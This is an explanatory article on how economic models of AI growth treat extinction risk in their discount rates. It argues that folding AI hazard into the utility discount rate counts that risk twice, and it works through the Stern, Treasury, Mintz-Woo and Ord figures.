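# Double counting of extinction risk in the discount rates of AI growth models

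## Discount rates, extinction hazards and models of AI risk

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight in a decision because it comes later. Governments and economists use discount rates to compare present costs with benefits that arrive decades or centuries from now. A difference of one or two percentage points can determine whether a distant benefit counts for a lot or almost nothing. Economists discount future benefits because future people will probably be richer, because most people prefer benefits sooner, and because there may be nobody left to benefit.

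Discounting future wellbeing because humanity might go extinct can lead to double counting in economic models that weigh faster growth from artificial intelligence (AI) against the chance that AI wipes humanity out. Suppose a planner gives wellbeing 0.1% less weight for every year of delay because humanity might not survive that long, then also applies an AI extinction risk of 0.1% a year when evaluating an AI policy. Applying both is correct if the first figure represents the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But if it already represents the risk from AI, the planner has counted that risk twice and gives wellbeing a century away a weight of about 82% instead of about 90%.

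### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

Models in this literature commonly include a planner, an imaginary, benevolent decision-maker who adds up wellbeing across people and over time and picks the policy with the highest expected total. Economists call this wellbeing "utility" and usually assume that it depends on consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year.

The consumption discount rate, r, applies to a dollar's worth of goods, while the utility discount rate, ρ, applies to wellbeing. Many economists call ρ the pure rate of time preference. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo prefers to speak of utility discounting, because the phrase contrasts clearly with consumption discounting and because the older term wrongly suggests that ρ can only reflect a preference about time, when it may also include a risk.

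The Ramsey formula, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out at length, connects the two rates:

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and γ, the utility curvature, is roughly the percentage by which the wellbeing from an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption grows by g a year, that wellbeing falls by about γg a year, and the planner discounts it by a further ρ a year for the delay.

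Greaves lists the values behind a well-known dispute over climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review for the British government, took ρ = 0.1%, g = 1.3% and γ = 1, which gives r = 1.4%. The 0.1% was his allowance for human extinction from causes other than climate change. William Nordhaus took ρ = 1%, g = 2% and γ = 2, which gives r = 5%. A million dollars of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. ρ accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from g and γ, which reflect how rich they expected future people to be and how much less they thought an extra dollar is worth to someone richer.

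The relevant discount rate for extinction is ρ, because extinction takes away a future person's wellbeing rather than a marginal dollar, and that wellbeing is not worth less because the person is rich. Greaves also stresses that the Ramsey formula holds only for projects small enough to leave the path of consumption nearly unchanged. Extinction is too large a change for the formula, so a planner who faces it has to calculate total discounted utility under each policy.

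### Hazard and survival

The extinction hazard, h, is the probability per year that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that humanity still exists at time t. To get from one to the other, the planner accumulates the hazard:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

With a constant annual hazard h, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−ht). At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, so the chance of extinction within the century is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because humanity can go extinct in a later year only if it has survived the earlier ones. Over a thousand years, the same hazard gives a 63% chance of extinction.

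Hazards from separate causes add, and the corresponding survival probabilities multiply. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI hazard of 1% a year, a number he describes as made up. At that rate, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving forty years. A background hazard of 0.1% a year from all other causes lowers that chance to 64%.

Long-run survival depends on the path of the hazard as well as its level today. If the hazard never falls below some positive floor, extinction is eventually certain. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard declines fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) simulates a case in which the hazard from human technology is about 0.1% today, rises for some decades and then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. In this case, the chance of never suffering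 such a catastrophe from today onward is about 65%, compared with zero if the hazard stayed at 0.1%.

Some models replace the yearly hazard with a one-off risk, p, taken for instance when humanity first switches on a powerful AI system. This multiplies the chance of survival at every later date by the same factor, (1 − p). A one-off risk of 9.5% and a yearly hazard of 0.1% for a century give humanity the same chance of reaching year 100, but the one-off risk puts the whole century at stake at the outset. The yearly hazard spreads the risk over the century, so extinction would probably come after some of it had passed, and if the hazard continues, it keeps lowering the chance of survival in later centuries.

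*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes an individual's death from extinction, though a purely selfish person has no reason to care about the difference. Such a person discounts the future at roughly the sum of the yearly risk of dying while others survive and the yearly risk of dying with everybody else. For a family line in which births exactly replace deaths, only the extinction hazard remains, because births can replace individuals but not the species. Jones's planner instead treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Jones grants that many people feel otherwise, which would support more caution than his results show.

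### Why utility can have a ceiling

Most AI growth models use one family of utility functions. In Jones's version, a person who consumes c in a year has utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where ū is a constant. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so utility rises without limit. With γ = 2, the second term becomes −1/c, which creeps up towards zero as c grows, and utility can never pass ū. The same happens for any γ above 1.

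The constant needs a number, and economists take it from what people pay to stay alive. In the United States, the sums that people accept or demand for small changes in their risk of death imply that a life is worth around $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that at this value a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The general formula for this value, at any level of consumption c, is

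v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

where u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings. Dividing by u′(c) turns wellbeing into consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it in years. The figure of six is an estimate with some play in it: Trammell and Aschenbrenner set theirs at about four, starting from an American estimate of five and adjusting for growth since 2019 and for poorer countries.

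Setting current US consumption to 1 and v to 6 determines ū for each value of γ, which makes the ceiling easy to see.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise a person's yearly wellbeing from 6 to 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0. A planner with this utility function has little to gain from even the fastest growth and much to lose, whereas a planner with γ = 1 can always find a level of wealth that justifies a further gamble. The value of a year of life, v, also rises much faster with consumption when γ is higher. Jones finds that consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10 if γ = 1, but by only 57% if γ = 2.

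Most evidence suggests that γ is above 1. The estimates Greaves collects include 2 to 4 from people's insurance choices and roughly 1.3 to 2 from British tax policy. It is unclear whether any of these estimates apply to extinction. The models use the same γ for attitudes to ordinary financial risk, to inequality, and to being richer later than now, and then apply it to the survival of the species. Growiec and Prettner (2025), who prefer a γ above 1, admit in *The Economics of p(doom)* that nobody knows how closely these attitudes are related.

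### How good existence is compared with extinction

Ordinary discounting models do not need ū, the constant in each person's yearly utility. If humanity survives equally long under every policy, ū adds the same amount to each policy's total and does not change their ranking. But if policy changes the chance of extinction, the planner counts ū over more expected years under the safer policy, so its size and sign can determine which policy the planner chooses.

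If γ = 2 and ū is left out, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Each further year of human existence would then lower total utility, so the planner would prefer extinction. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death at zero and adding a ū large enough to make life worth living. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, like Growiec and Prettner, avoid it by writing utility as (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero when c = 1. They choose units so that c = 1 is the level of consumption at which existence is no better than extinction. The ceiling on utility is then 1/(γ−1).

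That level depends heavily on the calibration. With γ = 2, it is one seventh of average American consumption using Jones's numbers, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3 it is about $11,000, and with γ = 1 it is about $100. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 and clearly appear to want to go on living. The functions are reasonable near the incomes that economists fitted them to, but much less reliable far below those incomes.

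Greaves notes that the standard discounting framework takes the number of people as given. Using its sum of utilities when that number varies, as it does most extremely with extinction, means taking a side in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. A modeller who assigns extinction a value of zero and adds up the utility of everyone who would otherwise have lived is assuming that it is a loss if future lives never begin.

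### What the AI models calculate

An AI growth-versus-extinction model compares two futures. In one, humanity does without advanced AI, and consumption grows at an ordinary pace; Jones takes 2% a year. In the other, AI raises growth to perhaps 10% a year, or far more, and brings a risk of extinction. The planner works out expected discounted utility in each, W₀ without AI and W_AI with it if humanity survives the switch, and adopts AI if (1 − p)·W_AI is greater than W₀. The largest one-off risk worth taking, the risk cutoff, is therefore

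p* = 1 − W₀/W_AI

If AI immediately raised everyone's utility from 6 to the ceiling of 7, and consumption would never grow otherwise, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The discount rate would make no difference, because it would scale the value of both futures equally. But consumption does grow without AI, so most of AI's benefit is reaching the same wealth sooner. A planner with a high ρ cares mainly about the decades in which that head start is largest, and accepts more risk to get it. Mistakenly including an extinction risk in ρ can therefore raise the extinction risk that the planner is willing to accept.

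Other versions of the exercise use a continuing hazard or calculate how much the planner would pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe, in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that much of the literature also treats the future without AI as perfectly safe. A modeller who does this but believes an asteroid could cause extinction can account for that risk only through the discount rate, since a constant hazard reduces the expected value of later years just as discounting does.

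### Notation

The utility discount rate, ρ, can have two parts. Impatience, i, discounts later wellbeing only because it is later. The background hazard, h_B, is the extinction hazard from all causes other than AI. If ρ contains only these two parts, ρ = i + h_B. The AI hazard, h_A, is the extinction hazard from developing or using AI, and the policy in the model can change it. The papers use other letters for several of these terms.

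| Symbol | Meaning | Letters in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Utility discount rate | δ in Greaves; ρ in the AI models |
| h_A | AI hazard | δ in the first model of Jones; m(t) in Growiec and Prettner; part of δ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose hazard covers all human technology |
| p and p* | One-off risk and risk cutoff | δ and δ* in the second model of Jones |
| S(t) | Survival probability | M(t) in Growiec and Prettner |
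| γ | Utility curvature | η in Greaves; θ in Growiec and Prettner |

A planner who counts everyone's wellbeing gives more weight to years with more people, and so subtracts population growth from the discount rate ρ. Jones's formulas therefore contain ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate.

The letter δ needs the most care because its meaning varies between papers. Stern uses it for the discount rate on wellbeing, Jones for the risk from AI, Trammell and Aschenbrenner for the hazard from technology in general, and Growiec and Prettner, in their AI model, for the rate at which machines wear out. Putting Stern's δ of 0.1% straight into Jones's equations would mistake a discount rate for the probability that AI causes extinction.

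## Extinction as a reason to discount the future

Most of the benefit of preventing climate change will go to people who are not yet alive. The utility discount rates that many economists used before Stern's review gave little weight to those people's wellbeing. In the review's second chapter and its appendix, Stern discounted their wellbeing at 0.1% a year, and the only justification he accepted was that they might never exist.

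### Stern's argument

Stern starts from the premise that the wellbeing of future people, if they exist, matters as much as ours. In Greaves's general formula for the value of a future, the planner multiplies the wellbeing at each date by a weight and adds up the results. Stern set this weight at 1 for every date. He conceded that many people care less about distant generations than about their own, but he could find no ethical defence of doing so.

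A planner who weighs everyone equally still has to deal with the chance that humanity ends. Let T be the unknown date of extinction. Wellbeing, u(t), accumulates until T and then stops. With a constant extinction hazard h, the survival probability is exp(−ht), so the expected total is

E[∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt] = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ht)·u(t) dt

The right-hand side is also the objective of a second planner, who is certain that humanity will last forever but discounts wellbeing at the rate h out of impatience. The two planners would make the same choices. Stern could therefore reject impatience and still use a positive ρ, equal to the extinction hazard. The equivalence also makes double counting hard to spot, since nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the discount rate reflects extinction risk or impatience.

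A single discount rate can represent extinction risk only if the hazard is constant. The planner also has to go by expected values, so that a 90% chance of a good century is worth nine tenths of a certain one, and the hazard has to be the same under every policy. Stern called the risk exogenous, meaning that climate policy cannot change it. If one policy made extinction more likely than another, applying the same discount rate to both would ignore the difference in their survival probabilities.

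Stern's standard example of such a risk is a meteorite. He also mentions nuclear war and a disease that kills a large part of the world's population, and he describes these as having little to do with climate change. The review's simulations include climate catastrophes as large losses of income, counted among the damages from emissions. Stern assumed the 0.1% figure rather than adding up the probabilities of meteorites, wars and diseases, and he thought it was probably on the high side.

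### Earlier versions

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick held that the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about the living. He allowed one exception, for the greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey, after whom economists named the Ramsey formula, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and attributed the habit to a weak imagination. His model assumed a community that goes on forever, so it had no extinction risk to allow for. But if wellbeing continues forever and the planner never discounts it, the total can be infinite under every policy, and the planner cannot say which policy is best. Ramsey avoided this problem by measuring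 how far each path fell short of the highest attainable wellbeing.

An extinction hazard solves the same problem more simply. With a constant annual hazard h, humanity lasts another 1/h years on average, so at 0.1% the expected total wellbeing from a steady level is a thousand years' worth. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal gave the argument in its modern form in *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979). They wrote that a planner who is not short-sighted may still discount future wellbeing, because later generations might never exist. Stern's reasoning follows theirs closely, but more depended on it, because his review attached a number to the risk and used it to recommend a climate policy to a government.

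### Is 0.1% the right size?

In the appendix, Stern works out what several candidate discount rates would mean if extinction were the only reason for them.

| Utility discount rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
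| 1.5% | 86.1% | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The table is mainly an argument against high discount rates. An economist who uses a rate of 1.5% and rejects impatience as a reason to discount has to believe that humanity will probably be extinct within a century. Most economists who use such rates do not believe this. They think some impatience is legitimate, which is a separate dispute.

But Stern saw that the first row was also hard to believe. He said that if humanity had always faced a 10% risk of extinction per century, it would be remarkable that we were still here. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of our species, is less than 1 in 10⁸⁶. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's record of survival to put an upper limit on the natural part of the risk. They concluded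 that the natural hazard is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The record might be misleading, because we can only look back on a past in which we survived, but they tested for this bias and found that it was unlikely to change the result much.

The weaker of those limits is 0.007% a year, so asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes can account for at most about 7% of Stern's 0.1%. If his figure is roughly right, nearly all of it comes from dangers that people have created, mostly within the last century, and humanity's long survival is not evidence that those dangers are small.

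The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agreed with Stern that planners should discount future wellbeing only for the chance that it never happens, but he thought Stern's rate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the risk of extinction over a century is 1%, and humanity can expect to last 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Ng's lower rate strengthens Stern's conclusion about climate policy because it gives more weight to people harmed by climate change in the distant future.

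The astronomer Martin Rees was gloomier, and in 2003 gave our civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Even odds imply a constant hazard of about 0.7% a year. But civilisation could end without humans going extinct. If some people survived and rebuilt, later generations would exist, and the argument for discounting their wellbeing would not apply.

The disagreement makes little difference over a few decades but a very large one over longer periods. At 0.1%, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. At 0.01%, the chance is 37%. A planner who is unsure which hazard is right would understate the long-run chance of survival by averaging the rates. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, the average is 0.1%, and the chance of surviving a century is 90.9%, almost the same as with Stern's figure. But the chance of surviving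 10,000 years is 18%, thousands of times higher than with a fixed 0.1%, because there is an even chance that the hazard is only 0.01%. A hazard that falls over time has a similar effect.

These long periods matter because a rate of 0.1% gives them so much weight. If yearly wellbeing stays constant, less than a tenth of the discounted total falls within the next hundred years. William Nordhaus, the most prominent critic of Stern's low rate, calculated that on the review's assumptions more than half of all climate damage comes after 2800. He meant this as an objection to discounting so little, but it also means that Stern's results depend heavily on an extinction risk that nobody can estimate well for this century, let alone for the ninth century from now.

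### Catastrophe in the British government's rate

The British government also includes catastrophe in its discount rate, at ten times Stern's figure. Officials use the Treasury's Green Book to judge whether public spending is worthwhile. A supplement to it, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), splits the utility discount rate into 0.5% for pure time preference, which it describes as society's impatience, and 1% for "catastrophic risk" (L). The Treasury adds 2% because it expects future people to be richer, for a total of 3.5%.

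When a project saves lives or improves health, officials leave out the 2%, because a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. They discount these benefits at 1.5%, two thirds of which is L, so a year of life saved fifty years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today.

L clearly means something much broader than an extinction hazard. If it were one, the Treasury would be planning for a 63% chance of extinction within a century. HM Treasury defines L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that project appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to be largest when incomes are high. The 2003 edition of the Green Book also included major wars and new technology that makes a project obsolete. Officials who appraise foreign aid have to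 consider that catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries, which could not be true of human extinction.

Stern knew of this practice and saw no conflict with his own figure. He thought a higher rate might suit individual projects, because a railway or a hospital can fail for many reasons that don't threaten humanity's survival. The Treasury then adopted part of his argument. For projects lasting more than fifty years, officials repeat the calculation, leaving out impatience but keeping L.

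In 2025 the Treasury commissioned an independent review of the whole discount rate, including whether L was still appropriate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that the guidance had put existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence into L "in unspecified quantities". They recommended removing individual mortality from the rate and accounting for obsolescence by lowering estimates of a project's benefits.

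They kept L at 1% but redefined it as a premium for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. A road that is busiest in boom years provides most of its benefits when people need them least, so those benefits should have a higher discount rate.

Freeman and Groom added a separate term of −0.5% for economic disasters. A deep slump or a war leaves its survivors poor, and an extra pound is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. The possibility of such a disaster is therefore a reason to save more for the future, which means a lower discount rate. The possibility of extinction raises the rate, because nobody would be left to spend the pound. An official who uses a single positive L for both gets the sign wrong for every disaster that people survive. This mistake most undervalues projects that protect against those disasters, and the review recommends discounting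 pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism at 1.5% instead of the standard 3%.

The new formula has no term for human extinction. For effects more than 125 years away, where extinction would matter most, the review recommends that officials analyse the effects on wellbeing directly instead of using a standard discount rate.

The Treasury cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in November 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Borrowing a discount rate from official guidance is risky because the meaning of L can change even when its value doesn't, as it did when Freeman and Groom kept L at exactly 1% but replaced almost everything it had represented.

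### What does 0.1% contain?

Stern defined his 0.1% to cover every cause of extinction that climate policy leaves unchanged. AI would have fallen under this definition if anyone had raised the question in 2007. Stern did not exclude AI, but he also did not intend the figure as an estimate that included it. He does not name AI among the possible causes, and he did not set aside any part of the figure for it.

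In a model of AI policy, the discount rate has to exclude the risk of extinction from AI, because the policy can change that risk. It can include the risk of extinction from climate change, which Stern had to leave out, as long as the AI policy does not affect it. Mintz-Woo has stated the general rule that the discount rate should include only extinction risks the policy does not affect. A modeller who copies Stern's number without redoing his reasoning therefore does not know which risks it covers.

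Published estimates of extinction risk offer a way to check. Most give a probability P for a whole period of n years, which converts to a constant yearly hazard by

h = −ln(1 − P) / n

Because hazards from separate causes add, subtracting the AI hazard from the total leaves the background hazard, h_B.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. These convert to annual rates of 0.182% and 0.105%, which leaves 0.077% for everything else. Engineered pandemics account for a large share of the remainder, at 1 in 30 for the century, while all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000.

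The background hazard is sensitive to Ord's heavy rounding. Adding up his separate figures for the causes other than AI gives 0.091%, not 0.077%. His definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent tyranny and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and people would still be alive after either. Their wellbeing would be lower, but a planner should not discount it as if they did not exist. Ord's figures are therefore too high, by an unknown amount, for use in a discount rate.

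The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced much lower figures. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. They debated for months and gave probabilities for the period up to 2100. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, which is much closer than Ord's definition to what is needed for a discount rate.

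The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes and 0.38% from AI. The median expert gave 6% from all causes, and the median AI specialist among the experts gave 3% from AI. The table converts these to yearly hazards over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

| Estimate | Total hazard per year | AI hazard, h_A | Background hazard, h_B | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
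| Ord | 0.182% | 0.105% | 0.077% | 58% |
| Tournament experts | 0.079% | 0.039% | 0.040% | 49% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.005% | 0.008% | 38% |

The tournament splits are rough, because subtracting the median answer to one question from the median answer to another may not give a figure that any participant believed. Still, the totals differ by a factor of 14, while AI's share varies only between about two fifths and three fifths. In each set, a planner who put the total hazard into the discount rate and then modelled AI separately would count a large part of it twice.

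The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI, which is the lowest, is somewhat doubtful because it rested partly on an expectation of slow progress that has proved wrong. Since 2022, AI has improved faster than most of the participants expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on how soon it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They could still be right about extinction, since AI can be very capable without killing everyone. Their estimate for the other causes is unaffected, and it is close to Ng's view that the true rate is at most a tenth of Stern's.

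More recent estimates have mostly concerned AI alone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control within the next hundred years. That is about 0.05% a year, half of Ord's figure. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

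Amodei's 25% estimate cannot be converted directly into a discount rate because it has no end date and does not refer only to extinction. If it did refer only to extinction, the risk would be 0.29% a year over a century but 1.15% a year over 25 years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 has a milder version of the same problem. If nearly all of that risk falls in the next thirty years, the AI hazard is about 0.35% a year during that period and close to zero afterwards, so no constant rate describes it well.

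An estimate of AI risk also depends on assumptions about what people will do to reduce it. Ord's figures account for the precautions he expected humanity to take, and he thought the risk would be higher without them. This is reasonable in a forecast, but a model that compares policies needs estimates of the risk both with and without the precautions. Estimates of the background hazard have the same weakness in principle, but AI policy should affect that hazard much less.

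With Ord's estimates, Stern's 0.1% is a fair background hazard for an AI model, slightly above the 0.077% to 0.091% that Ord's figures give for everything except AI. It is also almost exactly the hazard that Ord assigns to AI alone, so two modellers could both write ρ = 0.1% and mean entirely different risks. With the superforecasters' estimates, the background hazard is only 0.008%. Including AI would raise the hazard to 0.013%, and the remaining 0.087 percentage points of Stern's rate would have to be impatience, which Stern rejected.

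## When a risk may stand in the discount rate, and when it is counted twice

A planner can account for extinction risk either by multiplying each future year's wellbeing by the estimated chance that humanity is still alive then, or by raising the discount rate. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, gave economists the standard way of connecting the two methods for a consumer who does not know how long they will live. The same mathematics applies to a species. It explains why Stern could include extinction risk in his discount rate, and why an AI modeller usually cannot do the same with extinction risk from AI.

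### Turning a hazard into a discount rate

Suppose that humanity goes extinct at date T. A planner with impatience i values the years up to then at

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ exp(−it)·u(t) dt

Nobody knows T. With a constant extinction hazard h, the probability density of extinction at T is h·exp(−hT), because humanity has to survive until T and then go extinct. The expected value is therefore

V = ∫₀^∞ h·exp(−hT)·U(T) dT

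This expression goes through the possible extinction dates and adds up the years before each one. It is easier to go through the years instead. Year t contributes to the total whenever extinction comes later than t, which has a probability of exp(−ht). Adding up by year gives

V = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ht)·exp(−it)·u(t) dt = ∫₀^∞ exp(−(i + h)t)·u(t) dt

The planner can leave extinction out of the model and discount at i + h, where i is the rate of impatience and h is the annual risk of extinction. Stern relied on the same equivalence, but without impatience. With i = 1% and h = 0.1%, impatience gives wellbeing in year 50 a weight of 60.7%. Multiplying this by the 95.1% chance of survival gives 57.7%, the same weight as a single discount rate of 1.1%.

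Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, covers the more general case in which the hazard can change over time. The discount rate at each date is then the sum of the hazard and impatience at that date. Impatience can also be zero. The consumer in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* discounts later enjoyment only for the chance of dying before then, and Stern treated humanity the same way.

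As in Stern's argument, the hazard has to be the same under every policy, and the planner has to care only about the expected sum of wellbeing. The hazard also has to be unrelated to how well off people are. If extinction is more likely in the futures where people are poor, multiplying average wellbeing by the average chance of survival undervalues the future. Wellbeing after extinction has to be zero, or at least the same whatever the planner does.

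Bommier challenges the assumption that only the expected sum of wellbeing matters. Suppose a person will live through two periods, each good or bad. In one lottery, a coin decides which period is good. In another, it decides whether both are good or both are bad. Someone who just adds up wellbeing is indifferent between them. Someone with what economists call temporal risk aversion prefers the first, because it guarantees one good period.

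Bommier represents this attitude by applying a concave function φ to total lifetime wellbeing before taking the expected value. He leaves out impatience, but the person still discounts the future by more than the hazard. If wellbeing is constant at 1 a year and φ(x) = 1 − exp(−kx), his formula gives a discount rate of h + k, where h is the hazard. A planner with k = 0.1% would accept a guaranteed 566 more years of humanity instead of an even chance of 2,000 years or none. If the hazard is also 0.1%, this planner discounts at 0.2%, as if they had counted the extinction risk twice, although they have made no mistake.

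The extra k stays in the discount rate however small the hazard becomes. In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) also find that a planner who treats all generations equally but wants to avoid catastrophe can discount substantially even if the probability of extinction is infinitesimal. The planner in the AI models maximises an expected total, so k is zero and cannot explain a high ρ.

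Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, offer an ethical argument for maximising the expected total. They ask what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone, given that the person's generation gets to exist. People in that position would maximise total utility discounted for extinction, as Stern did in his review. The argument requires that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit, so it does not cover the case γ = 1, in which utility has no upper limit. It also assumes that the extinction process is exogenous, so it does not apply directly to a planner whose policies change the risk.

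### Which risks may go into the rate

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, generalises Stern's reasoning to events other than extinction. He allows a planner to discount for the chance of an event on two conditions. First, the event must be exogenous, meaning the model does not already include it and nothing in the model changes its probability. Second, once the event has happened, the rest of the future must be worth the same whichever policy the planner chose.

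An asteroid that kills everyone meets both conditions in a climate model. Emissions do not affect the chance of an impact, and after extinction no one benefits from a cooler planet. A plague that is unrelated to the climate but leaves survivors is also exogenous, but it does not make the policies equally good. The harm it does depends on how many people there are to infect, and earlier policies may have changed that number. Mintz-Woo concludes that a modeller cannot account for such a plague by adjusting the discount rate.

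In his proof, the planner lists every possible event with its probability and value, starting with the events that meet both conditions. These events add the same amount to the expected value of every policy, so they cancel when the planner compares policies. The remaining cases, in which policy makes a difference, have a total probability below one, and the discount rate applies that probability. The discount grows with time because an asteroid is more likely to have struck by a later date.

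One consequence is that the planner does not need to know how bad extinction is. Let x be the value of a year in which humanity is extinct, whatever that may be. A policy's expected wellbeing in year t is then S(t)·u(t) + (1 − S(t))·x. If policies A and B have the same survival probability, the difference between them in that year is

S(t)·(u_A(t) − u_B(t))

and x has dropped out. Mintz-Woo considers this the main practical advantage of his method, since extinction has a value of zero on some ethical views and no definite value on others.

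He also warns that discounting for an event the model already includes could count it twice. He was writing about climate models, which he thought did not have this problem. He concedes that no real event meets his conditions exactly, because large policies have side effects on almost everything, so the conditions can hold only in a simplified model.

### An estimate for climate policy

Mintz-Woo gives an illustrative utility discount rate of 0.12% for climate policy. Most of it is Stern's 0.1% for extinction from causes other than climate change. He adds 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth, which he puts at about 1% by 2100. Another 0.01% covers the chance that people stay on Earth but climate policy no longer affects them, perhaps because they live under domes or have copied their minds onto computers.

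The two smaller parts are not disasters. Settlers on Mars might be thriving, and Mintz-Woo discounts their wellbeing only because emissions cuts on Earth would not help them. AI policy might greatly help or harm them. A modeller who copied 0.12% into an AI model would be discounting the wellbeing of living people whom the policy affects.

Mintz-Woo gave AI almost no weight in this estimate. He mentioned futurists who believe that copying minds onto computers would require very advanced AI, but he considered the chance of such outcomes negligible. He also distrusted surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2035 and 2050, because forecasters have often placed the breakthrough 15 to 25 years ahead. He allowed that the small parts of his estimate could become larger than the extinction part if some technologies advanced very rapidly. AI has advanced quickly enough since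 2019 that anyone using his method today would have to re-estimate those small parts.

He also gives a range for the extinction part, from 0.05% to 0.42% a year, which he equates with about a 5% to 50% chance of extinction by 2100. The upper figure is too high. Over the 81 years from 2019 to 2100, a hazard of 0.42% a year gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.0042 × 81), or about 29%. A 50% chance needs a hazard of about 0.86% a year, about twice his upper limit. He also defines p in his conversion formula as the probability of the event, but the formula gives sensible rates only if p is the probability that the event has not happened.

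These slips do not affect the principle. It is harder to say how far ahead the rate applies. Mintz-Woo cites Dasgupta's warning against believing any model that puts probabilities on events one or two centuries away, and is tentative about extending his own rate beyond that. But at 0.12% a year, with constant wellbeing, almost nine tenths of the future's discounted value lies more than a century ahead.

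### The case for stating probabilities openly

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees that planners should give less weight to predictions that are less likely to come true, but he thinks it is a mistake to express this as a discount for time. His example is whether to expand nuclear energy, given that accidents might release radiation that kills people far in the future. At a discount rate of 5%, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The exact figure is nearer 300 million, which does not affect his argument.) If someone believed that a cure would by then have made such deaths a billion times less likely, they would have a good reason to worry less about them, but any deaths that did happen would matter as much as any others.

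Parfit objects that a time discount misstates our view by treating later harms as less important when we mean only that they are less likely. His more serious objection is that predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage every year.

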